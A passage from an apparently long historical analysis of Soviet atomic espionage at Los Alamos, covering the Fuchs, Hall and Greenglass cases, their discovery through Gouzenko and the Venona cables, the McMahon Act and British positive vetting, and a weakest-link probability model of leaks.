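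The rule seems to have held better among the machinists, at least at first. The staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wrote that Greenglass worked on part of the bomb without realising what it was until his wife told him. She had heard it from the Soviet network that wanted to recruit him. His later testimony suggests that he then learned a good deal outside his duties. He eventually became foreman of his shop.

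### Meetings outside it

Leaving the site was not difficult. Fuchs owned a second-hand car, and Richard Feynman, a young theorist who knew him well, told the FBI that Fuchs could easily have gone into Santa Fe whenever he liked. Feynman went to Albuquerque almost every week to see his wife, but Fuchs never asked him to carry a letter or parcel.

Soviet intelligence had trouble keeping in touch with its sources. Harry Gold, the chemist who acted as Fuchs's courier, first met him in New York early in 1944. When Fuchs moved to New Mexico that August, the KGB lost contact with him. Gold visited Fuchs's sister in Massachusetts, and in November the New York station told Moscow that Fuchs was at "Camp 2", its name for Los Alamos, and had not returned to Britain. The two men met again at the sister's house in February 1945. On 10 April Moscow described a report from Fuchs on the bomb, probably the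 one he had handed over in February, as "of great value". It also sent questions for him, including whether the bomb used fast or slow neutrons.

Gold met Fuchs in Santa Fe, New Mexico, in June 1945 and went to Albuquerque the next day to collect material from Greenglass. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account, describes how the two strangers recognised each other by matching halves of a Jell-O box top and how Gold gave the greeting "I come from Julius." Greenglass supplied sketches and written descriptions of the moulds for the explosive lenses. According to the Joint Committee, he also gave Gold a list of scientists at Los Alamos and another of people there who he thought might be willing to spy.

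The Soviet service normally kept its important sources apart, and the Joint Committee's staff thought the scientist spies had probably not known about one another. Sending one courier, Gold, to two sources broke this rule. It saved a second journey but meant that he could identify both men.

Hall used different couriers. While on leave in New York in October 1944, he gave his first report to Sergei Kurnakov, a journalist who worked for Soviet intelligence. A cable the next month described it as a report on the laboratory that named the project's key people. Saville Sax, the Harvard friend who had helped Hall look for a Soviet contact, then became his courier. Lona Cohen, a New Yorker whose husband Morris had also worked for Soviet intelligence before he joined the Army, took over in 1945. Accounts differ on whether she went to Albuquerque once or twice. Shortly before her death in 1992, she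 told the historian Walter Schneir that she had made at least one trip and thought she had probably met a scientist, but could not remember for certain. She took the papers to Anatoli Yatskov at the Soviet consulate in New York. Yatskov, who used the name Yakovlev, was also Gold's superior.

The evidence for Hall's deliveries is thinner than for those of Fuchs and Greenglass. Fuchs, Greenglass and Gold all confessed and described their meetings to investigators. The evidence on Hall depends much more on Soviet cables and on what people remembered decades later.

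### Three accounts of implosion

The most useful thing Moscow learned from Los Alamos was probably that a gun-type plutonium bomb would not work. Anyone who knew this would stop designing one and start on implosion. In his interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, David Holloway explains that the information was completely new to the Soviet physicists, who had no plutonium to measure. *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of a book by the historian Michael Gordin, calls it the most valuable information that Fuchs and Hall supplied.

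Hall was in a position to report on implosion first, though it is uncertain how much he reported and when. Ord credits him with a detailed description of the implosion bomb in October 1944. But the cable about the October meeting mentions only a report on the laboratory and the names of important people. In Ord's own table of what the spies delivered, the news that implosion might be useful arrives in March 1945, from an unknown source. Hall's first report was therefore probably less detailed than Ord suggests. The March news may have come from a later report by Hall or from the one Fuchs handed over in February.

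Fuchs gave the fullest account. He was a theorist who had worked on implosion, so he could supply the numbers and explain the reasons for them. Ord dates Fuchs's very detailed description of the bomb to October 1945, after Gold's second trip to New Mexico. Historians disagree about how complete Fuchs's account was. In a talk for the Carnegie Council (2010), Gordin said Fuchs and Hall conveyed only the basic idea of implosion, without scales or formulas, and left the Soviet scientists to work out the rest. Holloway believes Fuchs described the plutonium bomb in some detail, and the Joint Committee's staff wrote that he supplied extensive quantitative data in writing.

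Holloway is probably right about the bomb. Yulii Khariton, who directed the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, decided to copy the American design because they had information about it and were under pressure to work quickly. They almost certainly needed more than a basic idea of the design to copy it. Gordin's point is more convincing for the factories. He says that none of the stolen documents gave a scale, so the Soviet engineers could not tell from them how big the plants had to be.

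Greenglass's account was the weakest. He gave his contacts a diagram of the whole bomb with an explanation, and in 1951 he described the device in a crowded New York courtroom. But when a Soviet official in New York asked him for a mathematical formula for the lenses, he could not give one. Before the second trip, Gold suggested visiting Greenglass again as well as Fuchs, but his superior said it would not be worthwhile. After the war, Greenglass's Soviet contacts proposed that he study science, presumably so he would understand more of what he saw.

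The Joint Committee's staff ranked Greenglass last among the four spies they studied, behind Fuchs, Pontecorvo and Nunn May. They published this ranking in April 1951, just after a jury had convicted Julius and Ethel Rosenberg largely on his testimony, when it would have been easier to exaggerate what he had given away. They acknowledged that he might have known practical details of the lens moulds that Fuchs did not. His sketches were most reliable for parts he had made himself and much less reliable for the bomb as a whole.

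### Why a second source mattered

Beria, Stalin's security chief, took charge of the bomb project in late 1944, and he distrusted both his spies and his scientists. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of Holloway's book, Soviet leaders felt no urgency about the bomb even on the eve of the first American test, and a KGB officer attributed this to Beria's doubts. Holloway recounts that Beria, visiting a plutonium plant, asked how he could know that the metal in front of him was plutonium. When a physicist invited him to feel that it was warm, Beria answered that someone could have heated it.

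A single report on implosion was of limited use to the Soviets, because the source might have been under American control or might have misunderstood the work. Hall and Fuchs reached the KGB separately, through different couriers, and there is no sign that either knew about the other. An American deception would have had to control both men and keep their stories consistent. An honest mistake by one would probably have shown up as a disagreement with the other. When both reported that plutonium would not work in a gun-type bomb, the Soviets had much better reason to believe it than a longer report from either man could have given them. Greenglass's sketches added a little more support because they came from a workshop rather than from a theorist.

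Because all three men worked at Los Alamos, the agreement among their reports could show what scientists there believed, but not whether they were right. The test in New Mexico and the bombing of Nagasaki, which both used implosion bombs, showed in the summer of 1945 that they were.

Beria still made his scientists check everything. Gordin describes parallel laboratories that tested the same findings without contact with each other, and a separate team of German scientists who were to take over if the Soviet effort failed. Only the heads of the largest laboratories and their deputies could read the stolen material, and they had to sign for it. The secrecy had begun in 1942, when officials asked several scientists whether to resume nuclear research but did not tell them about the intelligence, according to The New York Review of Books. Kurchatov could not tell his staff where his ideas came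 from, so he proposed promising lines of research in seminars and let others do the work. He gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Many Soviet physicists believed they had built the bomb on their own and were shocked when the story came out in the late 1980s.

### Ten thousand pages and an invented spy

Ord cites a postwar Soviet estimate that the spies delivered a total of about 10,000 typewritten pages. In 1944, Kurchatov noted that the latest batch alone was about 3,000 pages. Gordin puts the very pertinent material at about 1,000 pages. These figures are compatible because research reports overlap and go out of date, and spies copy whatever they can reach.

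The total page count is a poor guide to what Los Alamos lost. Arthur Adams, the officer who ran Clarence Hiskey, supplied nearly 5,000 pages that reached Soviet military intelligence in the summer of 1944, when Fuchs was just arriving in New Mexico. If the estimate covers both Soviet services, Adams may account for almost half of it. But Weisskopf told the FBI that Fuchs could have given Soviet scientists intimate knowledge of the bomb's construction in a number of pages of notes.

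One of the sources Ord lists, "Perseus", probably never existed. Ord describes him as an unknown physicist who passed on 237 abstracts or summaries of research papers in the spring of 1943. The story became public in 1991, when Vladimir Chikov, a KGB colonel in public relations, wrote in a Russian magazine that Perseus was a physicist at Los Alamos whom the Americans had never caught. Most scholars now think he was invented. Klehr and Haynes, who identified Seborer, think he was probably a composite of parts of Hall's story and deliberate distortion. The invention advertised the KGB's skill and drew attention away from Hall, who was still alive.

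The story also has Perseus working at Los Alamos in 1942, before the laboratory opened. The cover name "Pers" in decrypted Soviet cables, which some writers took as support for the story, belonged to Russell McNutt, the engineer at Kellex. Ord takes his entry from Richard Rhodes's 1995 history, which was published before most of the evidence against Perseus had appeared. The 237 abstracts may still have been real documents that somebody else supplied.

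### How much time the intelligence saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. In his book *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway estimates that it could have had one by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence. He bases this on the strength of Soviet physics, noting that Soviet physicists had produced a good estimate of the critical mass before the German invasion stopped their work. In his interview he says only that the Soviet scientists could have gone ahead without the intelligence, but more slowly.

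The history of the uranium bomb gives some support to his dates. Holloway says that the Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, and that if it had come earlier, the first Soviet bomb would have been a uranium gun, which does not need implosion. So even if the Soviet physicists had known nothing about implosion and failed to work it out, they could have had a weapon soon after 1951. This would put a rough upper limit of two or three years on the time the implosion secret saved. The limit is not exact, because Fuchs had also given Moscow the theory of gaseous diffusion, and without that the enriched uranium might have come later still.

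Ord reports that writers often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet bomb project one to two years. The two-year figure comes from Rhodes and has little to do with Los Alamos. Rhodes reasoned mainly that Moscow learned in March 1943, rather than August 1945, that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb. Ord tentatively attributes this information to Fuchs, who was then still in Britain. But learning something two years early does not save two years if few people are working on it. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, and the crash programme began only after Hiroshima.

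The Joint Committee's staff estimated that Fuchs, Pontecorvo, Nunn May and Greenglass together saved the Soviet project 18 months or more. They argued that the American project would have been at least that far ahead if it had known early in the war what the Soviet Union knew by the end of 1945. They also argued that Soviet engineers could skip some of the work on separating uranium, because the United States had built three different kinds of plant and Fuchs had worked on the one that turned out best. However, the staff had no access to Soviet records, and Holloway found that the Soviet project pursued every path, as the American one had, evidently because it did not trust the intelligence enough to skip any.

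Other guesses from the time varied even more. After Fuchs's arrest, William Laurence, the science reporter of the *New York Times*, wrote that Fuchs's former colleagues at Los Alamos admitted he had brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least a year. Laurence himself thought it was at least three years and possibly as many as ten.

Gordin is the most sceptical. He told the Carnegie Council that the Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb "in not much longer" without any spies. The spies' material was incomplete, often out of date and in English, and checking it took an enormous amount of the project's effort. Gordin also argues that most of what the Soviet engineers needed was public. On 12 August 1945, before the war ended, the US government published an official account of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. The *Smyth Report* described the main methods of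 producing bomb material and the order of the work. The Soviet authorities translated it and distributed it widely, which they could never have done with the spies' reports.

Groves had approved the report on the principle that it should contain only what a well-equipped laboratory could discover within one or two years. By that standard, this one publication might have saved as much time as all the spies are usually estimated to have saved. The physicist Leo Szilard complained that it "clearly indicates the road along which any other nations will have to travel". Barton Bernstein, one of the historians in the symposium by Schweber and colleagues, thinks its effect on the Soviet project is still unclear because so much about that project remains secret. The report left out implosion, so Soviet engineers could learn from it how to organise plutonium production, but they needed their own research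 or the spies to learn how to use the plutonium in a bomb.

Uranium may have mattered more than either. The Soviet Union started its crash programme short of ore. By 1951 the project employed over 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium, many in East Germany. Khariton and a colleague had found 100 tons of uranium oxide in a German town in 1945, and Kurchatov said this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Even after the ore arrived, problems with the first plutonium production reactor forced the engineers to close it for a year.

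The Soviets could not use a bomb design until they had plutonium, which weakens the case that spying saved them much time. Knowing the design in 1945 saved time only if they would otherwise still have lacked one in 1949. They might well have lacked one, because their experimental reactor started up only in December 1946, so they could not have discovered the problem with reactor-made plutonium before 1947, and probably would not have until later. Los Alamos took about a year to get from that discovery to a working implosion bomb, with an extraordinary group of people and almost unlimited money. A Soviet team starting in 1947 or 1948 might just have finished by 1949, or might have needed until 1951.

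Gordin's point about checking does not remove the saving either, because confirming a correct answer is usually quicker than finding it, and the laboratories could check the design while the reactors were still under construction. Khariton said he and Kurchatov had copied the American bomb because it was faster. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate this, since it reduced his own credit. It therefore seems reasonable that all the intelligence together saved one or two years, but the Los Alamos material could account for anywhere from well under a year to nearly all of that.

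The hydrogen bomb offers a partial comparison, because Soviet leaders gave the intelligence to one group and withheld it from another. In 1948 Fuchs passed on what he knew of the "Super", a design that the physicist Edward Teller had presented at a Los Alamos conference in April 1946. Andrei Sakharov, a young physicist in the group that did not receive this material, thought of a different design with alternating layers of heavy and light elements, which the Soviet Union tested successfully in August 1953. Fuchs had accurately reported what scientists at Los Alamos believed, but this time they were wrong, and both the Soviets and the Americans found the "Super" design unworkable.

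Even a year or two could have mattered politically. According to Gordin, the 1949 Soviet test encouraged the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung to ask Stalin again for permission to invade the South, and Stalin agreed although the test had used up his only bomb. Gordin admits that the evidence is incomplete without the North Korean archives. If he is right, a Soviet test in 1951 would have come too late to influence that decision.

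### The project without the British Mission

Fuchs came to America with the British Mission. If the United States had kept the mission out, Moscow would still have had Hall, who could report that plutonium would not work in a gun-type bomb and explain the principle of implosion. It would also have had Greenglass's sketches and Seborer. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that Seborer gave the Soviet Union sensitive information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946. Fuchs would have remained a spy in Britain, with his knowledge of gaseous diffusion but without his eight months in New York or his nearly two years at Los Alamos.

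The Soviet scientists would therefore have known what kind of bomb to build, but with far fewer of the numbers. They would have had to do more of the calculations themselves or rely on what Hall, a very young physicist, could learn and remember. They would also have lost the best check on his reports. Greenglass could confirm that the laboratory was making explosive lenses, but could not confirm the physics. Seborer was an electrical engineer, and too little is known about what he delivered to say whether he could have filled the gap. Beria, who had doubted even the MAUD report, might have hesitated longer before committing scarce plutonium to the American design.

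Without the British, the Americans would have lost most on implosion. Peierls led the group that calculated how an implosion would develop, and James Tuck thought of the explosive lenses. Someone else might have thought of them, but the laboratory had little time to spare. The Joint Committee's staff found that American scientists almost unanimously believed the project would have been "materially delayed" without their British and Canadian colleagues. Groves thought the United States could have managed without the British, but he was an engineer, and the scientists were better placed to judge the work on implosion. The plutonium bomb might not have been ready in August 1945, but the uranium bomb probably would have been, because it did not depend on implosion.

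Keeping out the whole mission would thus have denied Moscow its best description of the implosion bomb, but it would also have slowed the American work on that bomb. Keeping out only Fuchs would have denied Moscow just as much, and Los Alamos would have lost only one gifted theorist. Peierls and Tuck would still have been there, and Bethe would have had to find someone else to do Fuchs's calculations. But Hall would also have been there, and he had already made contact with the Soviet Union by October 1944, two months after Fuchs reached Los Alamos.

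## How the spies were found and what the allies changed

Army investigators removed Clarence Hiskey and the Berkeley suspects during the war, but they missed Alan Nunn May and the four Soviet sources at Los Alamos. A Soviet defector exposed Nunn May in 1945, and Soviet cables led to Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass four or five years later.

### A defector in Ottawa

Igor Gouzenko enciphered telegrams for Soviet military intelligence at the embassy in Ottawa. On 5 September 1945, three days after Japan signed its surrender, he walked out with 109 documents and asked Canada for protection. The papers described a network of sources in Canada and pointed to Nunn May, who was about to return to Britain. The authorities let him leave, and he lectured in physics at King's College London while MI5 looked for evidence against him. He confessed in February 1946.

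Canadian police arrested about twenty people, and the courts convicted roughly half of them. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Nunn May was the only member of the ring who had given the Soviet Union atomic secrets. Gouzenko could expose only the people whose telegrams he handled. He had no reason to know about Fuchs and Hall, who reported to the KGB through New York.

His defection nevertheless made MI5 look again at the scientists it had cleared. According to Kassimeris and Price, it reviewed its records on physicists who were foreign-born or thought to be far to the left. In July 1946 its deputy head, Guy Liddell, wrote that it would need informants in every laboratory doing atomic work. Late that year Henry Arnold, the security officer at Harwell, reported concerns about Fuchs that led to the 1947 surveillance, which found nothing. No other security officer came so close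 to catching Fuchs without help from the cables. In May 1948 Harwell dismissed three junior researchers over their Communist connections, while Fuchs was still running its theoretical physics.

### A number in a cable

Soviet intelligence officers enciphered their cables by adding digits from a pad of random numbers. If the sender uses each page only once, nobody without a copy can read the message. But during the war the Soviet Union printed some pages twice. In the Venona project, American codebreakers found pairs of messages that shared a page and used them to slowly recover parts of the text.

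By 1949 they could read parts of several 1944 cables about a source with the cover name REST. One, dated 15 June 1944, reported that he had handed over a paper from a numbered series. The paper's number began with a 1, but the next digit was missing. REST appeared to be a British scientist with a married sister in the United States. In April 1949 the FBI showed this material to British intelligence officers, who also began trying to identify him.

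That August the FBI asked the Atomic Energy Commission what the series was. The Commission's security officer traced the series, with some difficulty, to the British scientists who had worked in New York in early 1944. Number 12, "Fluctuations and the Efficiency of a Diffusion Plant, Part 3", was by K. Fuchs, and an official familiar with the cable recognised the title. The FBI received the paper on 29 August 1949, the day the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

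MI5's main suspects were Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls, and it tapped both men's telephones and read their mail. At the end of October it told the FBI that it considered the case against Fuchs proved beyond reasonable doubt. The identification depended on a Soviet printing error and on an officer in New York who reported a document number to Moscow. The project's register of numbered papers also helped, because without it the cable would have narrowed the search only to British scientists with a sister.

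Using the cables in court would have revealed that the Americans could read them, so MI5 needed a confession. Its interrogator, William Skardon, began talking to Fuchs in December, and Fuchs signed a statement on 27 January 1950. Police arrested him on 2 February. At his ninety-minute trial on 1 March, he pleaded guilty to four charges, and the judge sentenced him to fourteen years.

### From Fuchs to the Rosenbergs

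Investigators then had to find the American courier who had received Fuchs's reports. The FBI arrested Harry Gold in May 1950, but accounts differ on how it found him. The Joint Committee wrote that the arrest followed Fuchs's description of Gold to FBI agents, who had begun questioning Fuchs in prison on 20 May. The FBI insisted that it had found Gold through its own investigation, not the prison interviews. In a secret summary that August, the Armed Forces Security Agency, which by then ran the codebreaking, credited the cables together with information from Fuchs and his sister (AFSA, 1950).

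These versions are easier to reconcile than they look. MI5 said that when Fuchs was arrested, it passed on every lead from his confession, so he could have helped the FBI months before its agents interviewed him. In those interviews, he picked out Gold's photograph. The FBI had also come across Gold before. In 1947 he had lied to a grand jury investigating Soviet espionage, and a court later convicted two of his associates of persuading him to lie.

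Gold confessed and led the FBI to David Greenglass, his other source in New Mexico. The FBI arrested Greenglass in June 1950, and he implicated his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. A jury convicted Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in March 1951, and the government executed them in 1953. The American wartime espionage law carried a penalty of death or up to thirty years in prison. Gold received thirty years and Greenglass fifteen.

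The jury never saw the cables, one of which might have helped Ethel Rosenberg. According to AFSA, a message of 27 November 1944 described her as a party member who knew about her husband's work but took no part in it because of ill health. Ruth Greenglass, by contrast, had a Soviet cover name and had carried the first request to her husband at Los Alamos. The prosecutors named her as a conspirator but never charged her, and she testified against the Rosenbergs.

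### The spies who escaped trial

The secrecy of the cables also protected Theodore Hall. A cable of 12 November 1944 gave his name in full, because the KGB had not yet assigned him a cover name. It also named his friend Saville Sax. By August 1950 American officials knew that both men had passed information to the Soviet Union and that both were at the University of Chicago. AFSA explained that the FBI could not arrest them, because nothing outside the cables indicated what they had done. FBI agents questioned the two men in March 1951, and neither confessed. Gold could not help the FBI, because Hall had used different couriers. The public learned about Hall only after the government began releasing the decrypts in 1995.

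AFSA's summary opened by claiming that investigators had identified and arrested all the major figures in the wartime atomic ring. This was too optimistic even by the summary's own account, since Hall was free. The summary also did not mention Oscar Seborer or George Koval. Koval had returned to the Soviet Union in 1948, and most people first heard of him in 2007, when President Vladimir Putin gave him a posthumous award. Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes publicly identified Seborer in 2019.

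| Person | First espionage | Discovery | Delay | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Nunn May | Early 1945, or 1942 by his last account | September 1945 | Under 1 year, or about 3 | Gouzenko's documents |
| Klaus Fuchs | 1941 or 1942 | August–September 1949 | 7 to 8 years | A cable and a numbered paper |
| Theodore Hall | October 1944 | By August 1950 | Under 6 years | Cables |
| David Greenglass | Late 1944 | June 1950 | Over 5 years | Gold's confession and cables |
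| George Koval | 1944 or later | 2007 (public) | Up to 63 years | A Russian award |
| Oscar Seborer | 1944 or later | 2019 (public) | Up to 75 years | Historians' research |

Some of the starting dates are uncertain. The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* dates Fuchs's offer to the Russians to 1942, but Fuchs said he made the decision after joining the British project in 1941. The last two discovery dates show when the public learned the names, and the authorities may have known earlier. Even the shorter delays were too long to protect the implosion design, which the Soviet Union had by the end of 1945.

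### Evidence in the wrong files

Some of the evidence against Fuchs had been in government files for years. The FBI had the captured German list, and both the FBI and British intelligence had the contents of Israel Halperin's address book, which Canadian police had seized after Gouzenko's defection.

The two governments had ways of sharing such material. A British liaison officer had been working at the American codebreaking centre for some time. On 22 September 1949 the FBI sent MI5 the German list, the address-book entry and what it knew about Fuchs's Communist brother-in-law. The FBI's man in London had sent the list to Washington, so British officials may already have had a copy.

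The Americans had lacked a reason to search for Fuchs by name. The Manhattan District gave the FBI his name in 1944, before the list or the address book had arrived. But neither the District nor, in 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission asked the FBI to investigate him, because both accepted British clearances. The reciprocal arrangement therefore spared the Americans an investigation of their own, but it also kept them from looking at information they already had. The cable finally gave them the number of a document, which led them to Fuchs.

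### Nunn May and the McMahon Act

The alliance had broken down well before Fuchs's arrest. Brown notes that the Quebec Agreement lost its force once the war ended. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. It put atomic energy under a civilian commission and ended most sharing with Britain and Canada.

McMahon had introduced his bill in December 1945. At first it was fairly liberal about research, and many scientists supported it. Its section on secrecy was titled "Dissemination of Information". In February 1946, news of the Canadian spy ring broke while the Senate committee was still at work. Wellerstein's *Liminal 1946* (2013) reports that Groves leaked the story to the press, although the ring did not greatly worry him. McMahon called Groves, J. Edgar Hoover and the Secretary of State to a closed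 session, where Groves told the senators about Nunn May.

The committee rewrote the section and renamed it "Control of Information". The new text made information about making atomic weapons secret from the moment it was produced, no matter who produced it or how, until the Commission chose to release it. The law called this information "restricted data". Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* suggests that this category might never have existed without Groves's leak. The article discusses Wellerstein's book, so it doesn't independently support his account, but the order of events is consistent with it.

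Congress would probably have passed some strict secrecy law even without the spy case. Before anyone in Congress knew about Nunn May, War Department lawyers had drafted an earlier bill with prison terms of up to ten years for breaking its security rules. The case gave supporters of tight control a strong argument when the milder bill was winning.

The case had less to do with the exclusion of Britain. Few in Washington knew what Roosevelt had promised. The private note he and Churchill signed in September 1944, which called for enquiries into Niels Bohr, also promised full collaboration after the war. American officials had misfiled their copy, and when the British produced theirs, the Americans doubted it was genuine. The Senate had not seen the Quebec Agreement either. In 1952 McMahon told Churchill that there would have been no McMahon Act if the senators had seen the agreement, though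 he may have been trying to please a guest. Holmes (2016), in *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958*, doubts that knowing about the 1944 promise would have stopped the law.

Nunn May's case therefore probably explains much of the harshness of the secrecy section. It can only have made senators less willing to make an exception for Britain, though they had no such proposal before them. The Senate passed the bill unanimously and the House by 265 votes to 79, at a time when the American and British governments still trusted Fuchs.

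### The quarrel over Fuchs

By 1949 Britain had some hope of restoring the exchange. Attlee told the Commons that talks with the United States and Canada had begun in Washington on 20 September and made good progress, according to Hansard (1949), the record of debates in the British Parliament. Two days after the talks opened, the FBI sent MI5 its evidence on Fuchs. When police arrested him in February 1950, the three governments suspended the talks, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), an article by the British Foreign Office's historians. Senator Eugene Millikin, a member of the Joint Committee, said the United States would have to take an inventory to see whether it had any secrets left.

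The FBI's more immediate complaint was that the British kept it from questioning Fuchs about his American contacts. It sent an agent, Lish Whitson, to London as soon as it heard of the coming arrest. Sir Percy Sillitoe, the head of MI5, told him that British rules barred an interview before the trial unless the prisoner asked for it. After the trial, the Home Office, which was responsible for prisons, objected that the time for an appeal had not run out and that Parliament was about to debate the case. British officials told Whitson privately that their government also feared the publicity, since the FBI had already embarrassed it by identifying Fuchs first. Whitson went home in March without seeing Fuchs.

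Hoover sent word that he was outraged. Sillitoe replied that he had supported the FBI's request, and that bringing in a new questioner before Skardon had regained Fuchs's confidence could have been disastrous. In April the Home Secretary refused the interview. The government relented in May, but at first it wanted the agents to avoid atomic intelligence and American officials never to mention the visit. The FBI rejected both conditions. It argued that any thorough interview would have to cover atomic intelligence, and that it could not keep the visit secret because it would have to report the results to the Atomic Energy Commission and possibly to Congress. Britain gave way, and two agents questioned Fuchs from 20 May to 2 June.

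Both MI5 and the FBI had reasonable positions. MI5 had shared its leads and had a legitimate interest in keeping Fuchs talking. But Gold stayed free for more than three months after Fuchs's arrest, and the FBI told the Attorney General that the delay had seriously impaired its search. Britain and the United States had no agreed procedure for investigating someone who had spied on them both, so they had to negotiate one through their embassies while the leads were still fresh.

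Kassimeris and Price call the Fuchs case hugely detrimental to British-American relations. *What's the Context?* finds that the case did not change the fundamentals of the relationship, partly because the Americans soon found spies of their own. The second view seems more accurate for atomic cooperation. The McMahon Act had already blocked most of it, so in 1950 Britain mainly lost an early chance to restore it.

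### Positive vetting and a common standard

In November 1950 Somerset de Chair, a Conservative MP, complained in the Commons of the "unfortunate stress" that the cases of Fuchs and Bruno Pontecorvo had put on relations with the United States. He urged Attlee to propose joint security arrangements to the Americans and Canadians (Hansard, 1950). Attlee said he was already giving the subject particular attention.

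Until then Britain had relied mostly on negative vetting, in which officials checked a person's name against MI5's records and went no further if they found nothing. In April 1950, two months after Fuchs's arrest, the Cabinet committee on subversive activities set up a second committee to consider a fuller check, known as positive vetting. According to Holmes, who draws on the Cabinet papers, the new committee proposed in October that police discreetly question the family and friends of people in about 700 posts that involved knowing all or an important part of a vital secret process or plan. The people being vetted would not know about the inquiry. The committee thought the FBI's open and elaborate system would be "repugnant to British thinking". Capacity was also a constraint, because MI5 could vet at most 2,500 people a week.

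Holmes points out that the definition would have covered both Fuchs and Nunn May. The inquiry might well have exposed Fuchs, because Max Born and others who had known him in the 1930s knew he was a Communist. But the Canadians, who already made some inquiries of this kind, told the committee that they rarely found anything that was not in the written records.

At a conference on atomic security in 1951, the British delegates proposed expanding the plan so that nobody in the three countries could see classified atomic information without passing "an open enquiry into his loyalty, character and background". The Department of External Affairs' *Report to the Combined Policy Committee*, in the Canadian archives, shows that the conference reported to the body that the Quebec Agreement had created. The expanded plan included a direct question about membership of Communist or Fascist organisations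 and had to be public, although the committee had wanted to keep its original scheme a closely guarded secret.

The committee doubted that all the information involved was vital, but it recommended going ahead because Britain wanted American atomic secrets and would not get them unless Congress changed the McMahon Act. It warned that Congress might not do so even if Britain did everything the Americans wanted. The ministers accepted the proposal that August, and Churchill's new government announced positive vetting early in 1952.

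Historians disagree about how far American pressure led Britain to adopt positive vetting in 1951. In *The Secret History of UK Security Vetting from 1909 to the Present*, reviewed by Gonzales (2026), Daniel Lomas argues that positive vetting was a distinctly British solution, prompted by the flight to Moscow of two Foreign Office officials, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean. But the committee on positive vetting had started work a year before they fled, and the papers Holmes quotes leave little doubt that officials designed the atomic standard to satisfy Washington. Lomas's account better explains the decision to extend the new checks to all secret work, since neither Burgess nor Maclean was a scientist.

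In March 1950 the FBI proposed that partners document each clearance for the Americans to see. The common standard met only part of that proposal. It provided for a questionnaire and a fuller inquiry, but according to Holmes, each country still judged its own people and did not have to show the others its evidence. In 1944 an MI5 officer had thought it best not to mention Fuchs's politics. Under the common standard, an official like him would have had more information to read, but he could still have kept it to himself.

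Separately, the United States, Britain and France adopted common security principles in June 1951. In 1952 they met in Washington, London and Paris to describe how each was applying the principles. They also planned to extend a programme of visits to each other's government offices and industrial sites. This went further than the Quebec Agreement, which had given nobody a right to make such visits.

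There is little direct evidence that the new checks stopped spies. In April 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wrote that the FBI and other agencies knew of no successful atomic espionage against the United States since mid-1946. This was weak reassurance, because the same agencies had needed years to find the wartime spies. Gonzales cites figures that Lomas recovered for 1967, when Britain processed 233,000 negative vetting cases and turned down 2,373 serving officials and 3,790 applicants. That is about 2.6 per cent of the cases, and far more people than earlier historians had thought, but the figures do not show how many of those turned down were dangerous. Positive vetting also had conspicuous failures, such as clearing Geoffrey Prime, who passed secrets from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, to the Soviet Union until 1977.

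The checks also did not quickly restore sharing. Congress loosened the McMahon Act slightly in 1954 and allowed a full exchange with Britain only in 1958, seven years after the conference. By then Britain had tested its own atomic and hydrogen bombs and had much more to offer. Holmes believes the new vetting improved Britain's standing in Washington, but observes that the Americans tended to treat security cooperation separately from nuclear cooperation. Better vetting may have removed an objection, but it seems unlikely to have been the main reason Congress changed the law.

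## Whether the weakest-link model fits the record

The common explanation of the breach is that three governments and their contractors shared the Manhattan Project's secrets, so the secrets were only as safe as the least careful party kept them. Economists have stated this weakest-link idea formally, which makes it easier to see what it assumes and to check it against the known spies.

### The rule

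Economists had usually treated the amount of a shared good a community gets as the sum of its members' contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when many people try for a single prize and one success is enough for all. In a correction to the article, Hirshleifer (1985) wrote the weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is member i's contribution and X is what the community gets. He also allowed for cases in between, where every contribution counts but the smaller ones count for more.

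Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) applies these rules to the security of computer systems, using the example of a city wall. The weakest-link rule applies when the defence depends on the wall's lowest point. Each builder weighs the value of his own safety against the effort of building, and nobody gains by building higher than the lowest stretch. Protection therefore settles at the level preferred by the builder with the least to gain for his effort. Adding builders weakens protection if they differ, because a larger group is more likely to include a very reluctant one, but it makes no difference if they are all alike.

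This last result does not hold for secrets, since twenty equally careful offices are more likely to leak than two. Groves's behaviour does not fit the rule well either. He guarded Los Alamos much better than Britain guarded the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, which a strict weakest-link reasoner would have thought pointless. He did so partly because the fences and censors were also meant to keep out German agents and stop gossip.

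### When every party holds the whole secret

Chance has to come into the model. Suppose several parties each hold the same secret in full, and party i has a probability pᵢ of leaking it. If the leaks are independent, the secret survives only if every party keeps it, so the chance of at least one leak is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If four careful parties each have a 5 per cent chance of leaking and one careless party has a 40 per cent chance, the chance that all five keep the secret is 0.95⁴ × 0.60, or about 49 per cent. The chance of a leak is therefore about 51 per cent. The table compares two ways of reducing that risk.

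| Situation | At least one party leaks | Two or more leak |
|---|---|---|
| Four parties at 5%, one at 40% | 51% | 8% |
| Careless party improved to 5% | 23% | 2% |
| Four careful parties improved to 2.5% | 46% | 4% |

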